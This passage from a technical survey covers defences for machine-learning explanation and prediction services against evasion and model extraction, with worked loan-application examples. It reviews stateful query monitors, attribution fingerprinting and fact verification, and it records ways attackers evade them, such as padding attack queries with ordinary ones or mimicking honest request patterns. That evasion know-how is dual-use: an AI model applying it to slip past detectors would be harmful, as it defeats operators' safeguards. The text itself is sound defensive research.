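The researchers tested the monitor against an attack by Tramèr and colleagues, which locates a tree's thresholds by repeatedly halving the range of one feature. On a wine-quality dataset, the attack needed 9,615 queries to recover the whole tree, which had about 89 leaves. When the monitor blocked the attacker after an alarm, the attack ended after 978 queries, having recovered 11 per cent of the leaves. On the other four datasets, it recovered between 9 and 20 per cent. To simulate an honest user, the researchers submitted the half of each dataset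 not used for training, and the final ratio never exceeded 0.2.

An attacker can lower the ratio by mixing in ordinary queries. When the attacker added 40 ordinary queries per attack query and drew them from half of the training data, the attack recovered all five trees completely. With a tenth of the training data to draw from, it recovered 29 to 76 per cent of the leaves.

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, object that nobody evaluated the method's false-alarm rate, which might be high because an honest client may explore large areas of the input space. The objection is a little harsh, since the simulated honest users caused no alarms. But each submitted a cross-section of an entire dataset, as a company checking many customers might, so the simulation didn't cover a person who asks only about one borderline case. Juuti and colleagues also consider the method unsuitable for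 neural networks, whose boundaries are far more irregular than a decision tree's.

Borderline cases are probably common among explanation requests. Someone who narrowly missed a loan has more reason to ask what would have changed the decision than someone who was far from qualifying. The same is true of a developer whose harmless installer was narrowly blocked by a scanner. If such a client sends one request, a ratio gives no information beyond the input's closeness to the boundary.

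Counterfactuals also remove the attacker's need to search. Suppose the lender's margin covers all inputs that score between −0.5 and 0.5. The applicant at (3, 2) scores −1.6, so the request for an explanation falls outside the margin. The service then supplies a point on the boundary, (3.96, 3.28), and only the later application at that point falls inside. An honest applicant who follows the advice submits the same application. The liar can leave the margin by telling a bigger lie and reporting (4.56, 4.08), which scores 1, while the honest applicant would have to earn and save more to reach that point.

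An explanation request for an input inside the margin is stronger evidence of misuse when the input is already approved, because honest clients seldom ask how to lose an approval. The second request in DualCF is of this kind.

### Recognising an altered input by its attributions

Another kind of detector examines how the classifier reached its decision. An altered input may have plausible values and still make the classifier rely on unusual features. The operator can use explanations such as feature attributions to detect this, whether or not the attacker received an explanation.

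Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, built such a detector for networks of connected devices like cameras and household appliances. The classifier is a neural network that labels network traffic as benign or malicious from 39 features. The researchers trained it on part of CIC-IoT2023, a public dataset of traffic from 105 real devices, with 33 kinds of attack.

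For each input, the detector computes a SHAP value for each of the 39 features. The researchers call this list of values the input's fingerprint. They trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, only on fingerprints of unaltered traffic. Because it has learned only the usual patterns, it should reconstruct an unusual fingerprint badly. The detector adds up the squared differences between the fingerprint and its reconstruction and flags the input when the total exceeds 0.02. The researchers chose this threshold so that 99 per cent of unaltered inputs in a validation set fell below it.

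The researchers generated altered inputs with three standard methods, FGSM, PGD and DeepFool. FGSM moves every feature by the same amount in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. PGD repeats this in smaller steps and keeps the total change within a limit. For comparison, the researchers used a second autoencoder that they had strengthened by adversarial training on FGSM examples.

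| Test on 10,000 inputs of each kind | SHAP fingerprints | Adversarially trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered inputs flagged by mistake | 45 | 265 |
| FGSM inputs missed | 52 | 1,023 |
| PGD inputs missed | 0 | 790 |
| DeepFool inputs missed | 96 | 3,351 |

*Errors of the two detectors in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues.*

The detection rate is thus at least 99 per cent for all three attacks, with a false-positive rate of 0.45 per cent. The attributions shifted a great deal, with the time between packets ranking 33rd in importance for unaltered traffic but second under FGSM and fourth under PGD. However, the published attributions for FGSM and DeepFool are identical for all 39 features, although the error counts for the two attacks differ. Two different attacks are very unlikely to produce identical attributions, so one set is probably a copying mistake.

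The 45 false positives may also be a poor guide to how often the detector would disturb honest users. Sharma and colleagues describe taking their fingerprints from malicious traffic, so the "clean" inputs appear to be unaltered attacks, and the test may have contained no honest traffic. In use, a detector would have to find successful altered attacks among honest traffic, because the classifier labels both benign.

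All three attacks calculated their changes from the classifier's internal parameters, not from explanations. The simulated attacker had full access to those parameters, and an attacker with that access does not need an explanation service. The attacks also targeted only the classifier, and an attacker who knew about the autoencoder could look for changes that evade both.

DeepFool is the attack most like a counterfactual search, since both look for a small change that reverses the decision, and the fingerprint detector missed it more often than any other attack tested. Counterfactuals written for people should be even harder to detect, because they change few features and keep the new values plausible, which may keep the attributions closer to normal. Measuring how much closer would require an experiment with inputs altered on the advice of an explanation service.

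In the lender's case, a fingerprint cannot help. With the average applicant at (5, 4), an application at (3.96, 3.28) has SHAP values of about −0.62 for a and −0.58 for b, whether the applicant's figures are true or false. Even with a neural network, the attributions depend only on the input, the model and the background data. The method can work where altered inputs take values that are rare among honest inputs, as manipulated network traffic might, but it cannot detect a false statement that would be ordinary if true.

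Sharma and colleagues also describe two earlier detectors. One, by Fidel and colleagues, uses the SHAP values of a neural network's inner layers. It was accurate on images, the only data it was tested on. The other, by Wang and colleagues (a different Wang from the DualCF researcher), looks for altered network traffic by combining closeness to the decision boundary with distance from ordinary data. That combination could avoid flagging some honest inputs near the boundary, because they should still resemble other honest inputs.

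### Matching inputs to issued counterfactuals

An operator who runs both the explanation service and the decision system could log every counterfactual and flag later inputs that match one. There appears to be no published detector of this kind, so what follows is reasoning from the lender's example. The closest published work is *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), which is about marking counterfactuals to recognise a model trained on them.

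If the service has issued the counterfactual (3.96, 3.28) and someone applies with exactly those values, the system flags the application. But an attacker has good reason to go a little beyond the boundary, perhaps to (4.26, 3.68). To catch that application, the system needs a tolerance of at least 0.3 standard deviations in each feature.

With only two features, this tolerance also catches people who never saw the explanation. If a and b are independent and normally distributed around the average applicant, about 14 per cent of applicants match in a, 22 per cent match in b, and 3 per cent match in both. That 3 per cent is for a single issued counterfactual, and there may be thousands. Chance matches are much rarer with more features. With ten independent features, each matched by a fifth of applicants, only about one applicant in ten million would match on all of them. Real features are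 not independent, so the true figure would be higher.

A match too close to be chance suggests that the applicant used an explanation, but not that they lied. If a service's advice works well, many applicants will produce such matches by actually making the changes it recommends.

An applicant whose reported savings match the counterfactual to the penny has more likely copied the figure than saved that amount, since real savings seldom stop at an exact target. This check would catch only careless liars, because anyone can add a few pounds to the figure. For features with few possible values, such as the number of open loans, an exact match is not evidence of lying. The log also records the time between applications. If savings grow by a year's salary in ten minutes, the change is worth questioning, although an inheritance can arrive overnight and an attacker can avoid this check by waiting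 before reapplying.

Honest applicants may also match a counterfactual only in part. *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) concerns people who make some of the recommended changes and then ask again. Suppose the applicant at (3, 2) raises a to 3.96 but cannot yet save more. At (3.96, 2) the score is about −1.02, so the lender still refuses, and a new explanation recommends about (4.57, 2.82). An applicant who reaches that point matches the second counterfactual, but the first predicted their final position poorly.

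The check misses attackers who learn from a counterfactual without copying it. An attacker can infer the lender's whole rule from one answer under the conditions Otto and colleagues describe. The attacker can then report (3, 4) or (5.67, 2), which also lie on the boundary but were never issued by the service. An attacker who uses a surrogate can likewise choose any input the surrogate approves.

An application that copies someone else's published counterfactual will match if the system compares it with the whole log, not just with the counterfactuals given to the same client. A match with another client's counterfactual looks more suspicious than a match with the applicant's own, but it may still come from an honest person in a similar situation who followed the same advice from a forum.

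### Verifying the changed facts

An honest applicant and a liar differ in whether the facts they report are true, so the operator has to look outside the request. An employer can confirm an income, and a bank statement can confirm savings. When a request matches an issued counterfactual in the log, the lender knows which entries to check. After the advice (3, 4), for example, it only has to verify b. The lender can then treat the match as a reason to ask for evidence, which an honest applicant can supply.

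*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models how such checks change people's choices. In its example, a refused applicant can honestly earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, falsify their income for 0.3, or falsify their assets for 0.2. Approval is worth 1. An applicant caught lying loses that approval and incurs a penalty of 1, for a total loss of 2. The expected cost of a lie is therefore its own cost plus twice the chance of detection.

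If the lender detects 5 per cent of lies, false income costs 0.3 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.4 and false assets cost 0.3, so the applicant lies about assets. At 40 per cent, the costs rise to 1.1 and 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. Lying about income stops being worthwhile at a detection rate of 15 per cent, and lying about assets at 20 per cent.

The numbers are illustrative, but they show that verification can prevent evasion that no check of the input would have detected. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that how easily people can fake a feature depends on the institution's checks as well as on the feature. In their model, the best level of checking is just enough to deter lying, because checks also wrongly accuse some honest people.

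In *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Chen and colleagues also study audits as a way to move people from misreporting to recourse. According to Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, the lender in that work announces its audit policy and a fine in advance, and may do better by spending part of the audit budget on making recourse cheaper.

Verification works only for facts that leave evidence elsewhere. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bank may therefore prefer to offer recourse to people whose features it can easily verify. A self-employed applicant with cash income might then get less advice than an employee, even if both are honest.

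Checking the changed facts also fails when the change is real but doesn't affect what the classifier is meant to predict. The applicant in Freiesleben's example does own the two pets, and a malware writer who follows a counterfactual has edited the file. Confirming the edit would clear both the malware writer and the developer of a harmless installer who made the same edit. To tell them apart, an analyst has to examine what each program does when it runs.

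## Comparing requests with earlier ones to detect a search for an evasive input

An attacker without an explanation has to find an acceptable input by trial and error. Each request may look ordinary, but the requests become more alike as the attacker gets closer to the decision boundary. A monitor that stores earlier requests can detect this pattern. Researchers have built such monitors mainly for services that return predictions, usually for images. An explanation service differs because it does much of the searching for the client.

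### How a monitor recognises a search

In the lender's example, the applicant who searches for the boundary by testing midpoints between (3, 2) and (8, 2) sends eight requests. They all have b = 2, and their values of a are 5.5, 6.75, 6.13, 5.81, 5.66, 5.73, 5.70 and 5.68.

A stateful monitor handles each of these requests in three steps:

1. It turns the request into a compact representation. For a loan application this can be the two numbers themselves, while an image needs something shorter than its thousands of pixel values.
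2. It measures how close this representation is to those of stored requests.
3. It raises an alarm if the request is too close to too many of them, and otherwise stores it.

Suppose the monitor calculates the average distance to the three nearest stored requests. The fourth request is the first with three predecessors, and its average is 0.52. The next four averages are 0.26, 0.13, 0.07 and 0.03. If the threshold is 0.1, the average first falls below it at the seventh request, so the monitor raises an alarm one request before the applicant finishes.

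### From nearest neighbours to fingerprints

Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed the original method of this kind in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). It stores each account's images separately. A neural network converts each image into 256 numbers, and the monitor averages the distance from each new image to the 50 nearest stored ones. They trained the network to give similar numbers to an image and to a rotated, shifted or brightened copy of it, because comparing pixels directly would make such copies look very different. They set the alarm threshold for the average distance so that 0.1 per cent of the training images would raise an alarm if all of them were submitted in random order.

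They tested the monitor on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, against two attacks. The first, NES, submits many random variations of an image to estimate which small change will move it towards the wrong class. The second, the Boundary Attack, starts from an image that already receives the wrong label and follows the decision boundary back towards the original. NES took 325,200 requests on average and caused 6,377 alarms. The Boundary Attack took 14,720 requests and caused 288.

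Both results equal one alarm for every 51 requests. The monitor clears an account's stored requests after each alarm and needs 50 stored requests before it can raise another, so it raised an alarm at almost every opportunity. Both attacks still succeeded every time, so the protection comes from closing the account after each alarm, which would force the attacker to open hundreds or thousands of accounts.

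*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes that attackers can easily get more accounts, so its monitor compares each request with those from all accounts and refuses individual requests. To compare images quickly, it gives each one a fingerprint. It rounds the pixel values, which range from 0 to 255, into steps of 50 and puts them in one row. It then applies a one-way hash to every run of 20 neighbouring values, turning each run into a number from which nobody can recover it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 such runs. The monitor keeps 50 of the hashes, chosen by numerical order, as the fingerprint and flags an image that shares more than 25 of them with a stored one. A slightly altered image keeps most of its runs and therefore most of its hashes.

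Blacklight detected every attack in tests with five attack methods and four image datasets. It took an average of two to seven requests to detect an attack, except for the Boundary Attack, which took 19 to 48. It flagged fewer than 0.1 per cent of ordinary test images. When it refused the requests it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 attempts. On the same CIFAR-10 attacks, the nearest-neighbour method flagged less than 2 per cent of requests, and of the attackers who simply carried on, 78 to 100 per cent succeeded.

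These fingerprints are unsuitable for short records. The network traffic in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues had 39 features, which would give only 20 runs of 20 values. Every run would include the twentieth feature, so changing that feature could change every hash. An operator with tabular data needs another measure of similarity, such as the number of features that differ.

### Malware, where similarity was not enough

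*MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tested stateful monitors on malware classifiers for Android and Windows. These classifiers represent a program by thousands of features that are either present or absent, such as a call to a particular system function, so an attacker can't change a feature slightly. The simulated attacker instead copied features from harmless programs into a malicious one and resubmitted it until the classifier accepted it, which usually took 100 requests or fewer.

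Copying many harmless features into a program at once can make the new version look very different from the old one while the malicious part stays the same, so a monitor that relies on distance can fail to link the two. Rashid and Such tried three older monitors: the nearest-neighbour method, a simpler one that counts differing features, and PRADA, which was designed to detect model copying. Against an attacker who had the classifier's training data, the average share of malicious programs that evaded detection ranged from 19 to 71 per cent, depending on the monitor and the dataset.

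MalProtect stores the latest 10,000 requests from all clients together and computes six scores for each new program. One measures the distance to the most similar stored program. Another counts the features the new program shares with a stored one, since every version has to keep the malicious core. Two scores measure whether the program has an unusually large number of features, compared with the training data and with recent requests. The last two make the same comparisons for the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, which is large for programs unlike those it was trained on. A second model, trained on simulated attacks and ordinary requests, turns the six scores into a decision.

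Without a stateful monitor, the same attack's average evasion rate peaked at 84, 94 and 91 per cent on the three datasets. The better version of MalProtect reduced it to 13, 5 and 6 per cent, and detected attacks after about two to six requests. Rashid and Such show the false-positive rates only in a graph. In it, MalProtect's rate stays close to that of the classifier alone, while PRADA's is much higher on nearly all the datasets.

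The score that most influenced MalProtect's decisions was the reconstruction error compared with the training data. This score depends only on the latest program, so much of the improvement may not come from storing requests. The score may also help less against counterfactuals, because a service that keeps them plausible will recommend programs that resemble the training data.

### Using the order of the requests

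Honest requests can also resemble each other, as when a camera submits successive pictures of the same street. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that a monitor should not base its decision on the single closest match, because honest requests sometimes match by chance. Their monitor links each new request to the most similar earlier ones and examines the network this forms. An attack tends to form clusters, because the attacker tries many variations of one input, then takes a step to a new input and tries many variations of that. In tests with mixed traffic, the monitor's false-positive rate was 0.04 per cent.

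*Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) compares the changes between requests. For successive requests x₁, x₂ and x₃, the changes are x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₂. The paper's measure, delta similarity, is the cosine of the angle between these changes. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Many attacks produce characteristic values of the cosine between successive changes. To find out how to alter an image x, an attacker might submit x + u₁, x + u₂ and x + u₃, where each u is random noise. The changes are then u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. With thousands of pixels, independent noise vectors are almost exactly at right angles and have almost the same length r. Only u₂ appears in both changes, with opposite signs, so their scalar product is about −r². Each change is about √2 × r long, so the cosine is about −r² / (2r²)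 = −0.5. The applicant who tests midpoints produces only 1 and −1, because all the changes lie on one line. Unrelated photographs give widely scattered values.

The monitor collects the latest 256 values in a histogram, and a small neural network classifies it as an attack or not. In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the detection rate was at least 99.4 per cent for each of six attacks and 100 per cent for two further attacks not used to train the network. The false-positive rate depended on how similar the images in honest requests were.

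| Honest requests | Blacklight | Delta similarity |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs in random order | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet photographs in random order | 0.16% | 0.03% |
| Street scenes from a moving car | 2.17% | 0% |
| Infrared images taken from the air at night | 16.92% | 1.29% |
| Heads in successive film frames | 25.47% | 17.99% |

*False-positive rates in the experiments by Park and colleagues.*

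Delta similarity also depends on comparing related requests. If the monitor treats requests from many clients as one stream, most of the changes it measures are between different people's inputs. When Park and colleagues mixed ten ordinary requests with every attack request, the detection rate fell to almost zero. Adding a filter that passed on only requests similar to a recent one raised the rate to over 99 per cent.

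*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) uses the order of the classifier's scores. An attacker chooses each request in response to earlier answers, so the scores tend to follow a pattern. In the midpoint search, the scores are −0.1, 0.65, 0.28, 0.09, −0.01, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, which approach 0. Successive camera pictures may be just as similar, but nobody chooses them in response to the scores.

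Their monitor has two phases. The first groups similar requests by comparing windows of pixels, as Blacklight does, but adds random rounding to make it harder for an attacker to learn what counts as similar. Once a group contains 15 requests, the second phase lists, for each one, the probability the classifier gave to the class it had predicted for the first request. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, which checks whether values in a series are related to earlier ones. The monitor raises an alarm if unrelated values would produce such a strong pattern less than 2.5 per cent of the time.

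In the main experiment, the researchers hid the first 50 requests of each attack among 5,000 unrelated photographs and 2,000 camera pictures. The average detection rate over five attacks was 100 per cent on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with false-positive rates of 0 and 6 per cent respectively. The highest false-positive rate for a single attack was 9 per cent. Blacklight's detection rates were 97 and 91 per cent, with false-positive rates of 31 and 42 per cent. The paper defines the false-positive rate in two ways, as the share of honest requests that the monitor flags and as the share of flagged requests that are honest. These can differ greatly, so the percentages are hard to compare with those from other experiments.

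A second experiment is easier to interpret because it counts whole sequences of 50 requests.

| 100 sequences of each kind | Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, ImageNet | Two-phase monitor, both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Noisy copies of one photograph | 97 | 76 | 0 |
| Successive camera pictures | 100 | 96 | 0 |

*Number of sequences flagged in the experiment by Lee and colleagues.*

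Lee and colleagues also adjusted Blacklight's settings to improve its overall accuracy. It then raised no false alarms in this test but detected only 53 of the 100 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 41 on ImageNet.

### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive limits on how well a monitor based on similarity can do. Their simplest case is easiest to follow with a single feature. The monitor rounds each input to the nearest whole number and flags it if an earlier input was rounded to the same number. Each honest input belongs to a different whole number, and causes a false alarm if it strays far enough to be rounded to another. The attacker takes an honest input and adds random noise with standard deviation β. The limit is then

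detection rate ≤ 1 − 2 × (1 − Φ(0.5 / β)) × (1 − false-positive rate)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the detection rate can't exceed 95 per cent for β = 0.25, 69 per cent for β = 0.5 or 39 per cent for β = 1. Accepting a false-positive rate of 10 per cent raises the middle figure only to 71 per cent. The published formula for several features is also valid but looser, because it counts only cases where the noise changes every rounded number, although changing one would be enough to escape.

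The researchers also derive a limit for monitors with an adjustable threshold. Let M be the average distance between two honest inputs. If the threshold is much larger than M, many honest pairs will count as similar. Keeping the false-positive rate at a given level therefore means that the threshold can be at most M / (1 − false-positive rate). The monitor detects only changes smaller than the threshold, so

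detection rate ≤ probability that the attacker's change is shorter than R × M / (1 − false-positive rate)

Here R accounts for distortion by the compact representation. It is the largest factor by which the representation stretches any distance, divided by the smallest. A higher R raises the limit, but a monitor may not reach it.

This limit matters only when the attacker's changes are about as large as the differences between honest inputs. For tiny changes to photographs, the limit is close to 100 per cent. Hooda and colleagues also tested Blacklight and PIHA, another hash-based monitor, on up to a million images from each of two collections. As the attacker's changes grew, the monitors raised more false alarms at the same detection rate. Larger changes also gave the attacker a less useful estimate of the direction in which to alter the image.

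An attacker who receives a counterfactual does not need such a search, because the service supplies one large change in a direction that works. In the lender's example, the step from (3, 2) to (3.96, 3.28) is 1.6 units long. If a and b are independent and normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and 2, two random applicants are 2.7 units apart on average. A threshold of 1.6 would connect the two requests, but it would also connect about 26 per cent of all pairs of unrelated applicants. The threshold of 0.1 that was enough for the midpoint search would connect only about one unrelated pair in 800. More features would make chance matches rarer at both thresholds.

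### When the service does the searching

No published work appears to test these monitors on requests for counterfactuals, so the following is inferred from how they work. Suppose the applicant at (3, 2) tells the explanation service that b can't change. The service returns (5.67, 2), the same point that the midpoint search needed eight requests to approach. The service searches for this point internally, so the monitor records only one request. If the applicant then applies with the new values, the second request is 2.67 units from the first.

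Two requests are too few for most of the monitors above. The nearest-neighbour method needs 50 stored requests before it can raise an alarm, and the two-phase monitor needs a group of 15. Delta similarity takes three requests to produce one value and 258 to fill its histogram. Blacklight can react to the second request, but only if it closely resembles the first.

The closest available evidence comes from simulations in which Li, Shan and colleagues shortened their recorded attacks. When they kept only 50 requests from each attack, Blacklight still detected 89 per cent of Boundary Attacks and all attacks of the other four kinds. When they kept only ten, it detected between 91 and 100 per cent of attacks for three kinds, but only 48 per cent of Boundary Attacks and 31 per cent of attacks using the label-only version of NES.

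They also simulated attackers who knew exactly how each change would affect the classifier. Blacklight detected one such attack, which needed 6.3 requests on average, every time, and another, which needed 3.1, 81 per cent of the time. These attackers are the closest to someone with a counterfactual, but they had to keep each image almost identical to the original. A counterfactual for a loan can change an income by half, so the detection rate on such data would probably be lower.

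An explanation service for images may be easier to monitor. A counterfactual image that differs only slightly from the original could share most of the original's fingerprint. Blacklight would then flag anyone who submitted it, including an honest user checking the explanation.

Oksuz and colleagues point out that researchers use "black-box" both for services that return only a label and for services that also return a counterfactual, so published detection rates against "black-box" attacks need careful reading. Chen, Carlini and Wagner tested only services that return a label alone, and they mention some evidence that detection is harder when the service also returns scores. A counterfactual helps the attacker even more than scores do.

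A malware writer who can't make the recommended change may ask about one version of the file after another, which can again leave a trail of related requests. If each counterfactual changes only a few features, the versions will stay similar, and counting differing features may work better than it did against the attackers in the *MalProtect* experiments. The operator should compare requests across the explanation and prediction services, because the writer may alternate between them.

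However, an honest developer, or a loan applicant who follows the advice in stages, would produce the same pattern of requests. The two-phase monitor can't be expected to tell these people from attackers. It can ignore camera pictures because nobody chose them in response to earlier scores, but an honest person seeking recourse chooses each step in response to the last answer. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) makes the general point for model copying that if an attacker's requests follow the same distribution as those of real users, no monitor can tell the two apart from the requests alone.

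### Keeping the explainer's own queries separate

A monitor placed directly in front of the classifier also records queries from the explainer, the program that generates explanations. These queries can look like an attack and trigger alarms about honest clients.

The experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests how often this might happen. LIME's altered inputs resemble the experiment's noisy copies of one photograph, and Blacklight flagged most sequences of those copies. Delta similarity would probably flag them too, because independent noisy copies give a value of about −0.5, as they do in an attack.

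The two-phase monitor flagged none of these sequences because the noise did not depend on earlier scores. It would probably still flag a search for a counterfactual. In the method of Wachter and colleagues, for example, each candidate depends on the previous candidate's score, so the scores should show the pattern the monitor tests for. Changing the detector would therefore only change which explanations cause false alarms.

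A more reliable solution is to label each run of the classifier as a client's request or an internal query, and to record the number of the request that caused it. The service has to assign these labels itself, because if it accepted them from clients, an attacker could mark a whole search as internal.

The operator should also keep internal queries out of the monitor's comparison store. The last internal queries in a counterfactual search tend to lie close to the counterfactual the service returns. If they were in the store, an honest applicant who followed the advice and reapplied at (3.96, 3.28) could match many of them and trigger an alarm. The operator can keep internal queries in a separate log so that an analyst can still reconstruct how the service arrived at an explanation.

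Labels do not help when clients generate explanations on their own computers. A company that audits a lender might run LIME against the prediction service, and its queries would look like ordinary client requests. The operator can ask such clients to register in advance. It can also offer explanations directly. Honest clients would then have less reason to run their own searches, so a search at the prediction service would be somewhat stronger evidence of an attack.

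## Detecting that a client is copying the model

A monitor that looks for similar requests can miss model extraction entirely. Requests become more and more alike when an attacker searches for one evasive input, but training a surrogate copy of the model requires varied inputs, because near-duplicates add little information. The service can detect extraction only while the attacker is still collecting answers, because the attacker then practices evasion on the surrogate without querying the service.

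Researchers have designed several monitors to detect model extraction. They tested all of those below on requests for predictions, so any conclusion about requests for counterfactuals is an inference.

### How PRADA works

Juuti and colleagues built PRADA to detect the copying of neural networks. It examines the distances between one client's requests. The distance between two random points in a bounded space, such as the space of all images of a given size, approximately follows a normal distribution, and the researchers expected the distances between an honest client's requests to do the same. The attacks known at the time began with some real or random inputs and generated many more, often by moving earlier ones by a set amount. This makes many of the distances nearly equal, which produces a spike that a normal distribution doesn't have.

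PRADA handles each request in four steps:

1. The classifier assigns the input to a class. The monitor measures the distance to the nearest input it has kept from the same client and class, and adds this minimum distance to a list. The first input in each class has nothing to compare with, so it adds no distance.
2. If the distance is above a threshold for that class, the monitor keeps the input in what the researchers call the growing set. The threshold is the mean minus the standard deviation of the distances at which earlier inputs joined the set, and it never falls.
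3. Once the list contains more than 100 distances, the monitor sets aside any that are more than three standard deviations from the mean and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, which measures how closely a set of values fits a normal distribution.
4. The test gives a number W between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect fit. The monitor raises an alarm if W is below a chosen value δ.

Suppose a client asks the lender about (3, 2), (1, 1), (4, 1) and (3.1, 2), and the lender refuses all four. The first input starts the growing set, with a distance of 0. The second is 2.24 units away, so the monitor adds it. The third is 1.41 units from its nearest neighbour, so the monitor adds it too, which raises the threshold to about 0.29. The fourth is only 0.1 units from (3, 2), so the monitor records the distance but doesn't keep the input. The growing set therefore stays smaller than the full record of requests.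 For simulated clients who each sent 6,000 images, it took up between 1 and 30 megabytes.

The formula for the test is

W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the mean, and the constants aᵢ reflect where the i-th smallest value of a normal sample would usually lie. With only three distances, the constants are −0.707, 0 and 0.707. The distances 1, 2 and 3 then give W = 1, while 1, 1 and 4 give W = 0.75.

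### What PRADA detected

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on a classifier of handwritten digits and a classifier of German road signs. They used two existing attacks, one by Papernot and colleagues and one by Tramèr and colleagues, and two of their own, T-RND and COLOR.

| Attack | Digits, δ = 0.96 | Road signs, δ = 0.87 | Road signs, δ = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot | 120 | 430 | 430 |
| T-RND | 130 | Missed | 440 |
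| COLOR | Not tested | 550 | 440 |
| Tramèr | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 |

*Number of queries before PRADA raised an alarm, in the experiments by Juuti and colleagues.*

Most alarms came soon after the attacker began to send generated inputs. Three attacks started with 100 real images of digits or 430 of road signs. The Tramèr attack started with 5,000 random inputs, and its late alarm does little harm because the attack copies neural networks slowly. At the lower δ for road signs, PRADA missed T-RND because T-RND's large steps happened to produce distances like those between real images.

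The researchers considered the lower δ to avoid false alarms. They simulated honest clients who sent random selections of images, and others who sent 207 series of 30 pictures, each series showing one road sign as a car approached it. Pictures within a series are close together and pictures from different series are far apart, so their distances don't follow a normal distribution. With δ at 0.94, the series caused many false alarms, while the other honest clients had a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, or one or two of 1,800 blocks of 50 queries. With δ at 0.87, none of the honest clients caused a false alarm.

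A loan broker who asks about several versions of each customer's application could cause false alarms in the same way, because the versions of one application would be close together but different customers' applications would be far apart.

Juuti and colleagues estimate that, to avoid an alarm, an attacker would have to send at least three to ten extra queries for each useful one, depending on the attack and the classifier.

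That estimate applies to attackers who generate their own inputs. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic et al., 2022) notes that PRADA does not generalise to attacks that use only natural data. This limitation applies to an attacker who submits real records and collects counterfactuals, because the service generates the artificial points and PRADA examines only what the client submits.

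PRADA may miss even a client who resubmits a counterfactual, as in DualCF, because it compares inputs only within a class, and a counterfactual by definition belongs to a different class from the input it explains. An operator could compare across classes and add the returned counterfactuals to the record, but this would change honest clients' distances in the same way, because they receive counterfactuals too.

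### Measuring how much a client has learned

Another kind of monitor estimates how closely the client could already copy the model. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) presents two such monitors for decision trees. Both express the client's progress as a percentage, called the extraction status, and warn the model's owner when it passes a limit.

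One of them trains its own surrogate, a decision tree, on each client's queries and answers. It then checks how well this tree sorts a validation set, a sample of labelled records from the owner. The measure is information gain, the amount by which the tree reduces entropy. Entropy describes how mixed a group is. If a share p of a group belongs to one of two classes, its entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 for an even mixture and 0 if all members belong to the same class. The extraction status is

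100 × information gain of the client's tree / information gain of the owner's tree

Suppose the validation set contains 50 approved and 50 refused applicants, so its entropy is 1, and the owner's tree separates them perfectly. The client's tree sorts them into two groups, one with 40 approved and 10 refused applicants and the other with 10 approved and 40 refused. The entropy of each group is 0.72, so the gain is 0.28 and the extraction status is 28 per cent, even though the client's tree classifies 80 per cent of the applicants correctly. If it classified 95 per cent correctly, the status would be 71 per cent, and an owner who set the limit at 90 per cent would still have had no warning.

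The other monitor measures coverage, the share of the input space that the client has explored. For each leaf of the owner's tree, it stores only the lowest and highest values that the client has submitted for each feature, which define a box. For each class, the monitor adds up the volumes of the boxes and divides by the total volume of that class. It then averages the results, weighting each class by how common it is.

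For example, suppose a and b both range from 0 to 10 and the owner's tree approves anyone with a of at least 5. A client asks about (1, 2) and (4, 8), which the tree refuses, and about (6, 3) and (9, 7), which it approves. The refused inputs span a box with an area of 3 × 6 = 18, which is 36 per cent of the refused region's area of 50. The approved inputs span 3 × 4 = 12, or 24 per cent of the approved region, which is the same size. If the classes are equally common, the extraction status is 30 per cent.

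In an explanation service, the client would also receive a counterfactual for each input, with the same b and with a at or just below the threshold of 5. Counting these four points would raise the extraction status to 48 per cent. Even that is too low, because the client could guess the whole rule from seeing that all four counterfactuals have nearly the same a. An operator who adapts a coverage monitor to explanations should therefore count the returned counterfactuals as well as the inputs, and set the limit lower.

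The boxes make sense for a decision tree because each leaf is a box. If two opposite corners fall in the same leaf, so does everything between them. The same isn't true of the curved regions of a neural network. The coverage method also doesn't work for categories such as occupation, which have no volume.

Kesarwani and colleagues tested the monitors on four decision trees hosted by the commercial service BigML, using random queries and the attack by Tramèr and colleagues. The coverage monitor's status followed the real accuracy of the copies fairly closely. The information-gain monitor at first overestimated the progress of the Tramèr attack. Every simulated client was an attacker, so the experiments do not measure a false-positive rate. An honest broker with varied customers would also cover much of the input space.

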